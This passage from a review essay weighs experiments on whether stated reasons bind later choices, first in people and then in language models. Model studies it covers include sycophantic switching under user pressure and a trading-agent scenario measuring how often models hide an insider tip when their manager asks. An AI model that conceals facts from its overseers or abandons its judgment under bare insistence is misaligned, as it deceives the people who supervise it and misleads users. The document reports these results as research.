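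People answered the same question each time, which is a more serious limitation for the manager's case. This is like asking her next month whether she still prefers A to B. The experiments show that her verdict on A might harden once she has defended it, but not that her reason, "A writes better", would affect how she compares two strangers. The researchers also didn't assign the reasons. Two people could give different reasons for the same answer about schools, and the experiments couldn't show whether the difference mattered.

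Two other studies reached conflicting results on whether defending false answers affects a related judgment. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues (2016) describe a survey conducted shortly before a Swedish election. The researchers altered people's answers on individual issues to go against their general left-wing or right-wing orientation, and almost half of the participants then shifted their voting intention in the direction of the altered answers.

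The second study that Strandberg describes took place in the United States during the 2016 presidential campaign. In New York, 136 people rated Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve leadership traits, such as trustworthiness, and 498 others did so online. The researchers moved many of the most one-sided ratings towards the middle and asked people why they were so open-minded. Most gave an explanation (94% in New York and 72% online), and some cited their upbringing or a job that required them to be unbiased. But when they rated the candidates' overall competence or favourability a few minutes later, their ratings were not measurably different from those of people whose answers had not been altered.

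Neither study compared people who explained false answers with people who only saw them, so the shift in voting intention could have come from seeing the altered answers alone. Such shifts may also fade. A 2014 experiment with faces by Taya and colleagues found a change soon after the swap but none a week later. Sivén and colleagues point out that participants had learned about the swaps before the second measurement, which may have undone the effect.

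### Arguing for a view one knows is not one's own

People in choice-blindness experiments think they are defending their own opinion, whereas older experiments asked people to argue for positions they knew the researchers had assigned. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue for particular predictions, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Those who argued aloud moved further towards the prediction than a passive control group. Strandberg and colleagues object that participants in studies like this could guess what the researchers hoped to find.

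*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) has since tested a related method on a much larger scale, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, some wrote one with little sense of choice, and some wrote about a neutral subject. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change in people who felt free, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they wrote. The researchers found no significant difference between the first two groups. But people who argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote the neutral essay.

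This suggests that putting a case into words can influence the manager even if she doesn't think of it as her own. It supports the earlier example of the sample script at the training session, where words affected a choice without making anyone answerable for them. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the essay writers also spent more time thinking about the issue than people given a neutral subject.

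### Explaining before choosing

Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that giving reasons can unsettle an attitude instead of strengthening it. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students tasted and rated five brands of strawberry jam. The ratings of students who gave no reasons agreed fairly well with those of trained tasters, with an average correlation of .55. The average correlation was .11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it.

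In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues had participants look at art prints and humorous posters and choose one to take home. Those who first thought about the reasons for their preferences chose the humorous posters more often than those who did not, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons mention features that are easy to put into words and sound plausible. For example, it is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is beautiful. They think people then adopt the attitude their reasons support and choose accordingly, but their original feeling later returns and they regret the choice.

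This experiment isolates the effect of giving reasons better than most, because the researchers decided who thought about reasons and nobody had yet made a choice to defend. It also shows that reasons affected the next choice, but it counts against the idea that the reasons last. If the manager picked her next employee by the standard she found easiest to name, she might regret it when her other feelings about him returned.

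This may be compatible with the Swedish experiments, where arguing strengthened an attitude, because people were explaining different things in the two procedures. Strandberg's participants looked for reasons to support a mark on a scale in front of them. Wilson's participants had no fixed position, so the reasons that came to mind could lead them to a new attitude. In both cases, people's attitudes followed what they had just said, and the effect weakened with time.

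Sivén and colleagues' early report on the first Swedish experiment also contains a small sign of the unsettling effect. They measured how far people's second ratings were from their first, in either direction. Even on answers that nobody had swapped, people who gave reasons ended up about 4 millimetres further from their original ratings a few minutes later. The difference had no consistent direction and disappeared within a week, so explaining a genuine opinion may have only unsettled it slightly.

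### Explaining an imagined success

Stating a reason might affect how well people do something, as well as what they choose. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Explaining Hypothetical Future Events* (1981). Before an anagram test, they asked some students to imagine having done well and explain why, and others to imagine having done badly and explain why. Among students who then said how well they expected to do, those who had explained a success both expected to do better and did better than those who had explained a failure.

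No earlier choice could have caused this difference, and the researchers decided which outcome each student explained. The students also invented their reasons, since they were explaining something that hadn't happened. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of explaining from the effect of imagining, because a student who explains a success also has to picture it. Other researchers have found that imagining something can persuade people by itself. An anagram test also gives people no chance to go against their reason on purpose, as the manager could by hiring the charming candidate.

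Its lesson for her may be about confidence. If she had explained to her colleague why A was likely to do well, she might have expected more of A, and perhaps helped him more. That would change how she treated A, but it would not make her any more likely to look for good writers next month.

### When a choice only reveals a preference

The sceptic thinks people's earlier choices explain their later ones. A large body of research that does not involve reasons seems to support this. In the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen object typically rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists call the total movement "spreading" and long treated it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

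In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that spreading, where people rank the option they chose higher and the one they rejected lower than before, would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. This happens because a ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and the choice adds information about it.

Suppose 100 people rank print X seventh and print Y ninth. Seventy of them prefer X, while thirty prefer Y and ranked the two carelessly. Everyone then chooses the print they prefer. When they rank the prints again, more carefully, the seventy leave X and Y where they were. The thirty put Y seventh and X ninth, so the print they chose has risen two places and the one they rejected has fallen two, a spread of four. Across all 100 people the average spread is 1.2 places, even though no one's preferences have changed.

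Chen and Risen tested this with 80 people and 15 art prints. Half of them ranked the prints, chose between their seventh and ninth, and ranked the prints again. The other half ranked the prints twice before choosing, so the choice could not have affected either ranking. The average spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference well within chance. When the procedure was repeated with 100 people who knew they would take home the print they chose, the average spreads were 1.94 and 0.94. This gave some sign that choosing had an effect, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

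Researchers could make the same mistake with reasons, because managers who cite writing as their reason may have cared about it all along. Accepted swaps in the Swedish experiments raise a closely related problem, because in both cases researchers sort people by a response that already reflects their attitudes.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using a comparison group that chooses last, as Chen and Risen did, or by arranging for everybody to make the same choice. They can also have people choose blindly, so that the choice reveals nothing about them, as in the holiday study in which people thought they had chosen destinations unconsciously. According to Johansson and colleagues, a follow-up to that study found changes lasting up to three years. Choice blindness also avoids the problem, because the experimenter decides at random which option people believe they chose.

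Evidence from such designs supports a modest effect of choosing on later preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants in all. They estimated the average effect at 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. So the sceptic is right that a choice can shape later preferences when nobody asks for a reason. Because these studies generally left reasons out, they don't show whether giving one adds anything.

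### Whether the speaker has to remember

The manager may forget what she said about A. On the commitment view, her colleague could still remind her. If the remark changed her, its effect might last even if they both forgot it.

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, seemed to show that a change in preference can outlast the memory of what caused it. They tested 12 patients with amnesia, who could not form new conscious memories normally, and 12 people of similar age without it. Participants ranked 15 art prints and later chose between two pairs of these prints, either their 4th and 10th favourites or their 6th and 12th. After a few minutes naming foreign cities, they ranked the prints again.

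In both groups, the chosen pair rose in the ranking and the rejected pair fell. The gap between the pairs widened by 2.33 places for the patients and 1.98 for the people without amnesia. There was almost no such change in a second set of prints, from which nobody had chosen. When asked which prints they had chosen and rejected, the people without amnesia were right 91% of the time for the prints they recognized from the choice. The patients were right 44% of the time, no better than guessing.

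Chen and Risen's objection applies to this study. About a third of the participants chose the pair with the lower-ranked prints, so the choices revealed a good deal about preferences that the first ranking had missed. The second set of prints does not answer the objection, because it shows only how much rankings drift when people are not sorted by a later choice. Chen and Risen compare the patients to their own participants who ranked twice before choosing. Like the patients, these participants had no memory of a choice when they ranked the prints the second time, because they had not made it yet, and they too showed spreading.

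Lieberman and colleagues accept that the patients' preferences may have changed at the moment of choosing, while they still had the choice in mind. If so, keeping the new preference would not require memory, but forming it might. They found the same pattern in a second experiment with people without amnesia who had to do a distracting task, though Chen and Risen's objection seems to apply to that result too.

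Nobody in the study had to give a reason, so it does not directly test whether a forgotten reason can still have an effect. The Swedish experiments come closer because their effect lasted a week, but the researchers did not ask what people remembered. In other work from the same group, people who accepted a swap later remembered the swapped option as their original choice. This suggests that the manager could remember her reason but forget where it came from. Next month she may sincerely remember comparing the candidates' writing, and her reason would then influence her through a false memory.

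An experiment could resolve some of this by asking people with amnesia to explain a swapped choice. If they later shifted towards the false choice more than patients who had only confirmed it, giving the explanation would have influenced them even though they didn't remember it.

### Having an audience

The experimenters in the Swedish studies were a kind of audience, and Strandberg and colleagues mention that giving reasons may have worked partly as a public commitment. They suggest testing this by varying the social role in which people speak, such as politician or entertainer.

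For *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on controversial political issues and for the thoughts that went through their minds. Some people expected their answers to stay confidential, while others expected to justify them to someone. Among those who expected to justify their answers and had not yet taken a position, people who knew the listener's view tended to move towards it, while people who didn't know it thought in more complex ways and considered objections. People who had already stated a position put most of their effort into defending it.

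If the manager's colleague asks for her reasons before she has chosen, and she doesn't know whom he prefers, she may look at the candidates more carefully. If he asks afterwards, as in the example, she is likely to look for ways to defend A. But the experiment does not separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of taking a position. It concerns how people think once they are committed to a view, and gives them no second case in which to keep to their reason or abandon it. The manager might even abandon her reason in order to defend her choice. If A's writing turned out to be poor, she could say she had really hired him for his energy.

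Experiments on promises include a later choice. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), the economist Christoph Vanberg had pairs of people exchange messages by computer. One member of each pair then chose between an option that paid only him and one that paid him less but was likely to pay his partner well. Many people had promised in their messages to choose the second option.

People might keep such a promise because they value keeping their word, or because they don't want to disappoint someone who is counting on them. To tell these motives apart, Vanberg gave some of the decision-makers a new partner. The new partner did not know about the change and might be counting on a promise that someone else had made. The decision-makers did know, and could read the earlier messages. If they cared only about disappointing people, they should have chosen the generous option equally often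 whether the promise was theirs or someone else's. They chose it more often when they had made the promise themselves.

This fits Geurts's view that a commitment holds between a particular speaker and a particular hearer. Expectations seem to matter as well. In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) found that people were more generous towards someone they had made a promise to when they had reason to think that person expected more of them.

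Promises are the clearest evidence that saying something can bind later conduct even when the listener cannot enforce it. But both sides know that a promise is explicitly about the future. When the manager says "A writes better", she is talking about a candidate and, by implication, a past decision, and she may not realize that her colleague has taken it as a guide to what she will do next. The evidence from promises would be much more relevant if she had said "I always hire the best writer".

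### What would settle the question

No experiment described here matches the design with candidates A to D, which sets a person's stated reason against their earlier choice.

The simplest version of that design would let people make their own first choice. The researchers would then randomly assign everyone who chose A to a question about either A's writing or A's experience. Because people choose before the researchers assign the question, Chen and Risen's objection does not apply. If the people who had talked about writing then hired the good writer more often, the difference would have to come from the question, their answers to it, or both. Comparing them with the group who only rated the samples would help to separate the two effects.

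This version would not guarantee that the reasons were confabulated, since some people really would have chosen A for his writing. Only a swap guarantees that, but it requires a much larger experiment. The researchers would have to analyse everyone they assigned, including people who noticed the swap, because dropping those people would bring back the sorting problem. If participants corrected half of the swaps and the reasons affected only people who accepted the swap, a difference of 20 percentage points among them would shrink to 10 in the whole sample. The researchers would then need about 390 people for each reason instead of about 95.

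The researchers could test whether an audience matters by borrowing Vanberg's change of partner. Half of the participants would make their second choice in front of the person who had heard their reason, and the other half in front of a stranger. Choosing in front of a stranger would be like the manager's move to a firm where nobody has heard her praise A. Calling everyone back a week later would show whether any effect lasted.

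## Whether a language model holds to a choice it has made and explained

Suppose the manager's chatbot has recommended A because "A writes better", and later in the same conversation she asks it to compare the two applications again. If it still recommends A, the cause could be the applications, its earlier recommendation or the reason it gave. Researchers can separate these causes by deleting or altering the earlier text and repeating the question.

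### Showing a model its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked language models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. The model replied with a single letter. A second prompt repeated the question, showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place, and invited the model to change its answer. In most cases the prompt also included another language model's answer and accuracy rate. The researchers invented this adviser, choosing whether it agreed, disagreed or offered no opinion and setting its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

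Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, on 2,000 questions. Gemma switched answers 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. It never switched when its first answer was shown and the adviser offered no opinion. A larger Gemma model and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also switched less when the prompt showed their first answer.

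Some of the switching with hidden answers is chance. If a model gives one latitude a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, two independently drawn answers will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Showing the model its first answer removes most of this variation, even when that answer was the less likely latitude. When the adviser offered no opinion, GPT-4o switched 35.2% of the time with its first answer hidden and 0.7% of the time with it shown.

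Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities Gemma gave to the two letters, adjusted to match how often it was right. Its confidence was about right with the answer hidden and no advice, but far too high with the answer shown, since a model's own earlier guess is not new evidence about a city.

Gemma might have copied the letter in its earlier reply. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. So it doesn't blindly copy its earlier reply when a mistake is obvious, but it might when it is unsure, as it often would be about the latitude of a small town.

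Another possibility is that models give anything in the context more weight than what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model needed no outside knowledge. It still switched less often when shown its first answer, 17.2% of the time against 33.2% when not shown it.

The most informative test changed only the source of the first answer, crediting it to another language model of similar size. Gemma then switched 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown, which is not a significant difference. Showing the answer had strongly influenced Gemma when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

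Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from a drive for self-consistency. A less psychological explanation is that developers train chat models on conversations in which the assistant's replies fit together, so the models learn to stay consistent with text marked as their own. The prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown but did not describe Gemma's own answer that way, which may have led Gemma to discount what the other model said.

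None of these models gave a reason, so the experiment shows only that a model tends to keep to its choice. If the manager's chatbot behaves similarly, it could keep recommending A even if it had never mentioned writing.

### How easily advice overturns the answer

The same models often switched answers when the adviser disagreed. After opposing advice, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was shown. GPT-4o switched 83.8% of the time even when its first answer was shown, so seeing that answer did little to prevent switching.

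A model can reasonably switch its answer when an accurate adviser disagrees. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the models' changes in confidence with those Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The probability that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, and the probability of the reverse is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The model's confidence should fall to 0.225 / 0.4, or about 56%, so it should keep its answer.

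With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have when the adviser disagreed. In the example, a fall that large would take the model from 75% to about 27%, and it would switch. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence moved only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Even when the prompt described the adviser as right half the time, which makes its advice worthless on a question with two options, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 77%.

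Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training on human ratings, which can reward models for deferring to other people's opinions. They add that deference alone doesn't explain the results, because it would also make models overreact to agreement. It also wouldn't explain why models become more confident when they see their own answer.

### Telling people and models that they chose the other option

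Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a choice-blindness experiment on people and a related one on language models. Both used pairs of chatbot replies like those developers ask people to compare when collecting preferences to train models on.

Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to pick the better reply from 20 pairs. After some choices, they were asked to explain their decision. On four of the 20 trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. One participant had chosen a reply explaining how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The page showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

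The 91% includes many people who didn't clearly defend the reply they had rejected. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, then checked the results. In 42 cases, people described the swapped reply, as the participant who read about Lucifer did. In 69, they described the reply they had actually chosen, perhaps because they were writing from memory and barely looked at the page. The other 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to classify. Wu did not ask people to choose again, so this experiment doesn't show whether giving a reason affected their later choices.

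The experiment on models used 200 pairs of replies and fifteen models from eight companies. Each model chose a reply and explained why. The next message calmly stated that the model had preferred the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

These rates are far lower than the 91% for people, but the two tests are not equivalent. The models' choices and explanations were still in their context, whereas the people had no record of theirs. People would also be hard to fool if they had such a record in front of them.

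In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 completely abandoned a reason that was still in its context. It had chosen reply B and criticized reply A as "unhelpful and repetitive". When told in the next message that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused, clear and relevant and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent, without mentioning its earlier verdict.

### What the written explanation adds

To see whether the explanation mattered, Wu repeated the test with the models giving only the label of the reply they preferred. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model changed in the opposite direction, and six almost always caught the false statement whether or not they had explained their choice.

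The rise from near zero to over 50% described in the abstract of Wu's paper was the most extreme case. For most of the models, there is no clear evidence that writing an explanation made them harder to mislead.

The result for DeepSeek-R1 is still striking, because "B" contradicts "you preferred A" as plainly as a paragraph praising B does. R1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, but Wu removed it, leaving only the label. R1 seems to have needed more than the label to hold to its choice.

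The explanation could have helped in two ways. Its content may have mattered, since a model that has just called A repetitive would contradict a specific criticism if it went on to praise A. Or the explanation may have worked by repeating the choice, since a paragraph in favour of B gives the model many more words that conflict with the false statement than the choice alone. Wu could have tested this by adding a condition in which the model's earlier reply repeated its preference for B at the same length without giving a reason. If R1 had resisted the false statement equally well in that condition, its stated reason would have mattered only as a reminder of its choice.

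It is also unclear how much acceptance reveals about a model's verdict. The model was asked what made the other reply stronger, and a cooperative model might list that reply's merits without agreeing that it had chosen that reply. Wu used GPT-4o-mini to classify answers as acceptance or not, and a second model's classifications matched 95.8% of the time. But these classifications don't show which reply the model would have picked if asked to choose again.

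### When the user simply disagrees

Wu also tested open pressure, in which the message said that the user thought the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider, without misstating the model's choice. The median rate at which models gave way was 91.4% across thirteen models. The other two were left out because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false statement.

Most of the models that gave way would have corrected a user who misreported their choice. Wu concludes that they gave way to comply with the user, not because they had lost track of what they had said. A written reason can therefore keep a model accurate about its earlier choice without making it stick to that choice. If the manager told her chatbot "You recommended B", it would probably reply that it had recommended A. If she told it "I think B is much better", it would probably switch to B, even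 though its remark about A's writing would still be in the conversation.

Giving way had some merit here, because the models were judging which reply was better for a user, so the user's opinion was relevant. Many of the comparisons were also close. The people in Wu's experiment agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. Deferring to someone else when two options are nearly equal doesn't necessarily mean abandoning one's principles.

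But the user gave no argument, and a model that weighed the user's opinion against its own reasons should have kept its choice more than one time in eleven. Someone who takes her stated reason seriously would also explain why it no longer counts. Wu's classification shows whether the models gave in to the user, but not whether they withdrew their earlier reasons or ignored them.

These rates may not apply to newer models. None of the fifteen models dates from 2026, and Kumaran and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before. Wu's models also differed from one another, as some almost never accepted a false statement about their choice while others did so in about a third of trials.

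### Essays about Putin

In the experiments described so far, models chose an answer and in some cases explained it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-4o to argue for a particular position, then tested whether its stated opinion shifted to match. The method adapts dissonance experiments in which people write an essay against their own view.

GPT-4o wrote 50 essays favourable to Vladimir Putin, 50 critical of him and, for comparison, 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. After each essay, the researchers said they were moving on to an unrelated task and asked the model for its "true perceptions" of Putin rather than answers based on the essay. It rated his leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision on seven-point scales. Its overall rating was about one standard deviation higher after the favourable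 essays than after the statistics essays, and about one standard deviation lower after the critical ones.

A second study, with 900 conversations, tested whether giving the model an apparent choice mattered. In half of the conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations, where zero is the average across all the conversations.

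| Essay | Told which to write | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Critical of Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The model's opinion of Putin was more positive after it wrote a favourable essay than after it wrote a critical one, by 1.76 standard deviations when the prompt dictated the essay and by 2.32 when it offered a choice. For the critical essays alone, choice made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant when the researchers used only the numerical ratings. They attribute this to the offer of a choice generally raising ratings of Putin, which would have hidden part of the effect.

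Lehr and colleagues tested whether the effect of choice arose because GPT-4o wrote better, more persuasive essays when it had a choice. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Taking these ratings into account did not noticeably reduce the effect.

Lehr and colleagues accept that favourable text in the context may make later text more favourable, and that this could explain why GPT-4o's opinion shifted even without a choice. But they argue that this effect should not depend on whether the model chose its essay. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they say their results do not indicate consciousness or free will.

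A text predictor can pick up more from its context than this argument implies. In ordinary writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician is more likely to admire him than someone ordered to. A model that has learned this pattern should express a more favourable opinion after a freely chosen essay than after an assigned one, even if it has no opinion of its own to protect.

The comparison with people is also complicated, because the replication across 39 laboratories found no significant effect of being free to refuse. GPT-4o therefore fit the predictions of dissonance theory better than the people in the theory's largest recent test did. It may have learned those predictions from the many descriptions of the theory in its training data, although nobody has shown this.

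### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that the results can be explained without GPT-4o having a sense of self. They reran the first Putin study, but in some conversations the user's message supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. They tested this through the ordinary chat interface, through the API, and with the whole exchange in one block of text that labelled the essay as the model's or the user's. In all three versions, the ratings varied with the essay's position, whoever had written it.

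This is good evidence that an argument can influence a model that didn't write it, which weakens any claim that the first Putin study shows self-consistency. But an effect can appear whoever wrote the argument and still be larger for one author than the other, so the important comparison is between the sizes of the two shifts. Cummins and colleagues did not rerun the second study, so they did not test why offering a choice increased the effect.

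They argue more broadly that the context is not a rival explanation, because everything a model writes depends on it. This is true, but it also means that neither side can show whether a model treats its own words differently from other people's just by pointing to the context. The experiment on latitudes suggests that models sometimes do, since the same letter influenced Gemma only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

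Both results can be right. An essay contains arguments and a consistent tone, which could influence a model whoever wrote them, while a single letter shows little except that somebody chose it. If the manager pasted in a colleague's long note praising A's writing, it might influence her chatbot as much as a note of its own would, but the colleague's bare vote for A might not.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues rejected the charge that they had treated the model as a person. They pointed out that they had described GPT-4o as mimicking human dissonance and had said their results do not indicate sentience. They also presented new data, which they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter. Even a clear finding that a model's own essay affects it more than a user's essay does would show only that the model is sensitive to authorship. Further tests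 would be needed to show that the model holds itself to what it has written.

### Commitment or continuation of the text

A language model always continues the text in its context, so any commitment it makes must work through that process. Its earlier words can influence what comes next simply because they are in the context. This influence looks like commitment only if it depends on whether the model gave those words as its own view, whether it has since withdrawn them, and whether anyone has given it a good reason to withdraw them.

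Authorship is the easiest of these to test. A chatbot might recommend A in 60 of 100 runs when the context contains no reason, in 85 when it has written "A writes better" itself, and in 80 when the same sentence appears as a colleague's opinion. In that case, 20 of the 25 extra recommendations would come from the sentence regardless of who wrote it, and five would depend on the chatbot having written it. The sentence would have to be the same length and in a similar place each time, because these differences may also affect the model's choice.

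Sensitivity to authorship would not be enough to show that a model holds to its commitments, since it might give all its own words extra weight. A commitment should also lapse when both sides agree that the words were not meant. If the manager asks her chatbot to write a paragraph praising A as a writing exercise and then asks for its honest recommendation, the paragraph should not affect the answer. GPT-4o did badly on a similar test. Researchers asked it to write essays, and its ratings followed what it had written even after the prompt told it to set the essays aside.

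A committed speaker should also respond differently to good objections than to mere insistence. The manager could tell her chatbot that someone else wrote A's samples, or she could tell it only that she prefers B. If it drops its recommendation equally often in both cases, the reason it gave isn't helping it hold to its choice. Wu tested only insistence, and Kumaran and colleagues found that even an adviser no better than chance could often change Gemma's answer. Researchers would still need to give the same model sound objections, poor ones and no argument at all, and compare its responses.

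Finally, they could look at what a model does with its old reason when it changes its choice. DeepSeek-V3 praised the reply it had just criticized and did not address the contradiction. A model could instead say that it had been wrong to call the reply repetitive and point to the passage it had misjudged. Chatbots apologize so readily that such a statement would be weak evidence by itself. It would mean more if the model then kept the corrected view when a user, without giving a reason, pressed it to change back.

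## Whether the content of a model's stated reason guides its next choice

When the manager's chatbot writes "I recommend A because he writes better", it adds both a choice and a standard to the conversation. If it keeps recommending A, it may only be repeating the choice. The standard has an influence of its own only if the chatbot's answers follow it when the facts change, for example when someone swaps the two writing samples or brings in new applicants. Most of the experiments on models described so far repeated the same case, so they couldn't separate the influence of the standard from that of the choice.

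### Recalling a choice and recalling a reason

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested what a model can report about a choice it was supposed to have made in secret. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After a few yes-or-no questions, Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen, and the answers included all ten.

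The answers differed only because the software drew them at random when the question was asked. The context was the same in every run, so any leaning towards one number was the same too. The models had made no earlier choice that they could forget.

In another version, the prompt said that the secret choice was option 8, and the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov also let the software draw a choice and left it in the conversation. The model's later preference followed that choice in about 99% of the continuations. Its explanations fitted whichever option the software had drawn, so they can't have been reports of why that option came up.

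Suppose the manager tells her chatbot to decide privately between A and B, asks it about something else, and then asks for its decision and reason. The chatbot will probably answer as if it had decided earlier, but it may not have decided anything until it wrote the answer.

Shkolnikov also tried supplying a reason along with the choice. The prompt said that the model had picked option 8 because it was even-numbered, and the models gave that reason when asked to explain the choice. So models can recall a reason from their context as well as a choice, but the experiment didn't test whether they would use the reason in a later choice. To test that, one could offer ten new options and compare how often the model picks an even-numbered one after this reason and after a different one.

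### Following a stated aim

Another of Shkolnikov's experiments did ask models to act on a stated purpose. The prompt described an automated trading system called Alpha, which had received a confidential tip about a merger, bought the shares and made a profit. Its manager then asked whether Alpha had known about the merger in advance. The models answered for Alpha, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly they preferred the answer that hid the tip.

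Some prompts told the model that its objective was to maximise quarterly returns. Shkolnikov also varied whether hiding the tip would protect the gains or forfeit them. The objective made both models more inclined to hide the tip in either case, whereas a model that acted on the objective's content would hide it more often when that protected the gains and less often when it forfeited them. When the questions were positively worded, the objective raised Gemma's preference for hiding the tip by 12 percentage points if that protected the gains and by 3 points if it forfeited them. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points.

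The objective may have worked mainly by association, since stories about profit-driven traders often involve concealment. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably pass separate checks of whether they understood which answer would cost money. A model that doesn't understand the payoffs can't be expected to serve the objective well.

The models followed a more explicit instruction much more closely. When the prompt spelled out a tactic, attributing the trade to public analysis and leaving out the source, the preference for hiding the tip was about 48 points higher for Gemma and 24 points higher for Qwen than when the prompt gave only an aim and the circumstances. The tactic practically dictates the answer. A stated reason such as "A writes better" is more like the aim, because it doesn't name the next person to hire and leaves the model to work that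 out.

### Supplying what the rejected candidate lacked

Shkolnikov wrote those aims into the prompt. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, instead tested reasons that models generated. Each question came with four or six candidate answers and a short profile of each. The model picked a candidate, then named one it had ruled out and the fact missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi added that fact to the profile and asked the question again.

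In one case, the question was which of two films, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for rejecting another candidate, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence from another film's profile that gave the director's death as 2010 and adapted it to *The Hole in the Wall*. The adapted sentence was false, but this didn't matter for the test because the model's only objection was that the information was missing.

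An edit might change a model's choice regardless of the edit's content, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length, which described the film as a season of Chilean football. Rastogi also added each sentence to the profile of *The Subterraneans*, a film the model had not mentioned.

| Profile edited | Sentence added | Llama's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
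| *The Hole in the Wall* | Director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| *The Hole in the Wall* | Chilean football | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| *The Subterraneans* | Director's death | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| *The Subterraneans* | Chilean football | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

Here the model correctly identified in its complaint what would change its choice. But the new choice was bad, because *The Hole in the Wall* is not one of the two films in the question.

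The next table covers the largest run. Each pair of numbers counts the questions on which one edit led the model to choose the edited candidate and the other did not. The first number is for the first edit, and the second is for the other edit.

| Edits compared | Three models, four candidates | Same models, six candidates | Three other models, four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in the rejected candidate's profile | 25 to 7 | 32 to 15 | 10 to 6 |
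| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in an unmentioned candidate's profile | 17 to 6 | 22 to 5 | 13 to 4 |
| Irrelevant sentence, in the rejected or an unmentioned candidate's profile | 19 to 9 | 36 to 9 | 11 to 9 |

The 25 to 7 result gives an odds ratio of 25/7, or 3.57. It stayed statistically significant after a correction for twelve comparisons, and when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the odds ratio doesn't count the questions on which both edits had the same result. The missing fact did better than the irrelevant sentence on a net 18 of about 380 questions, or about 5%.

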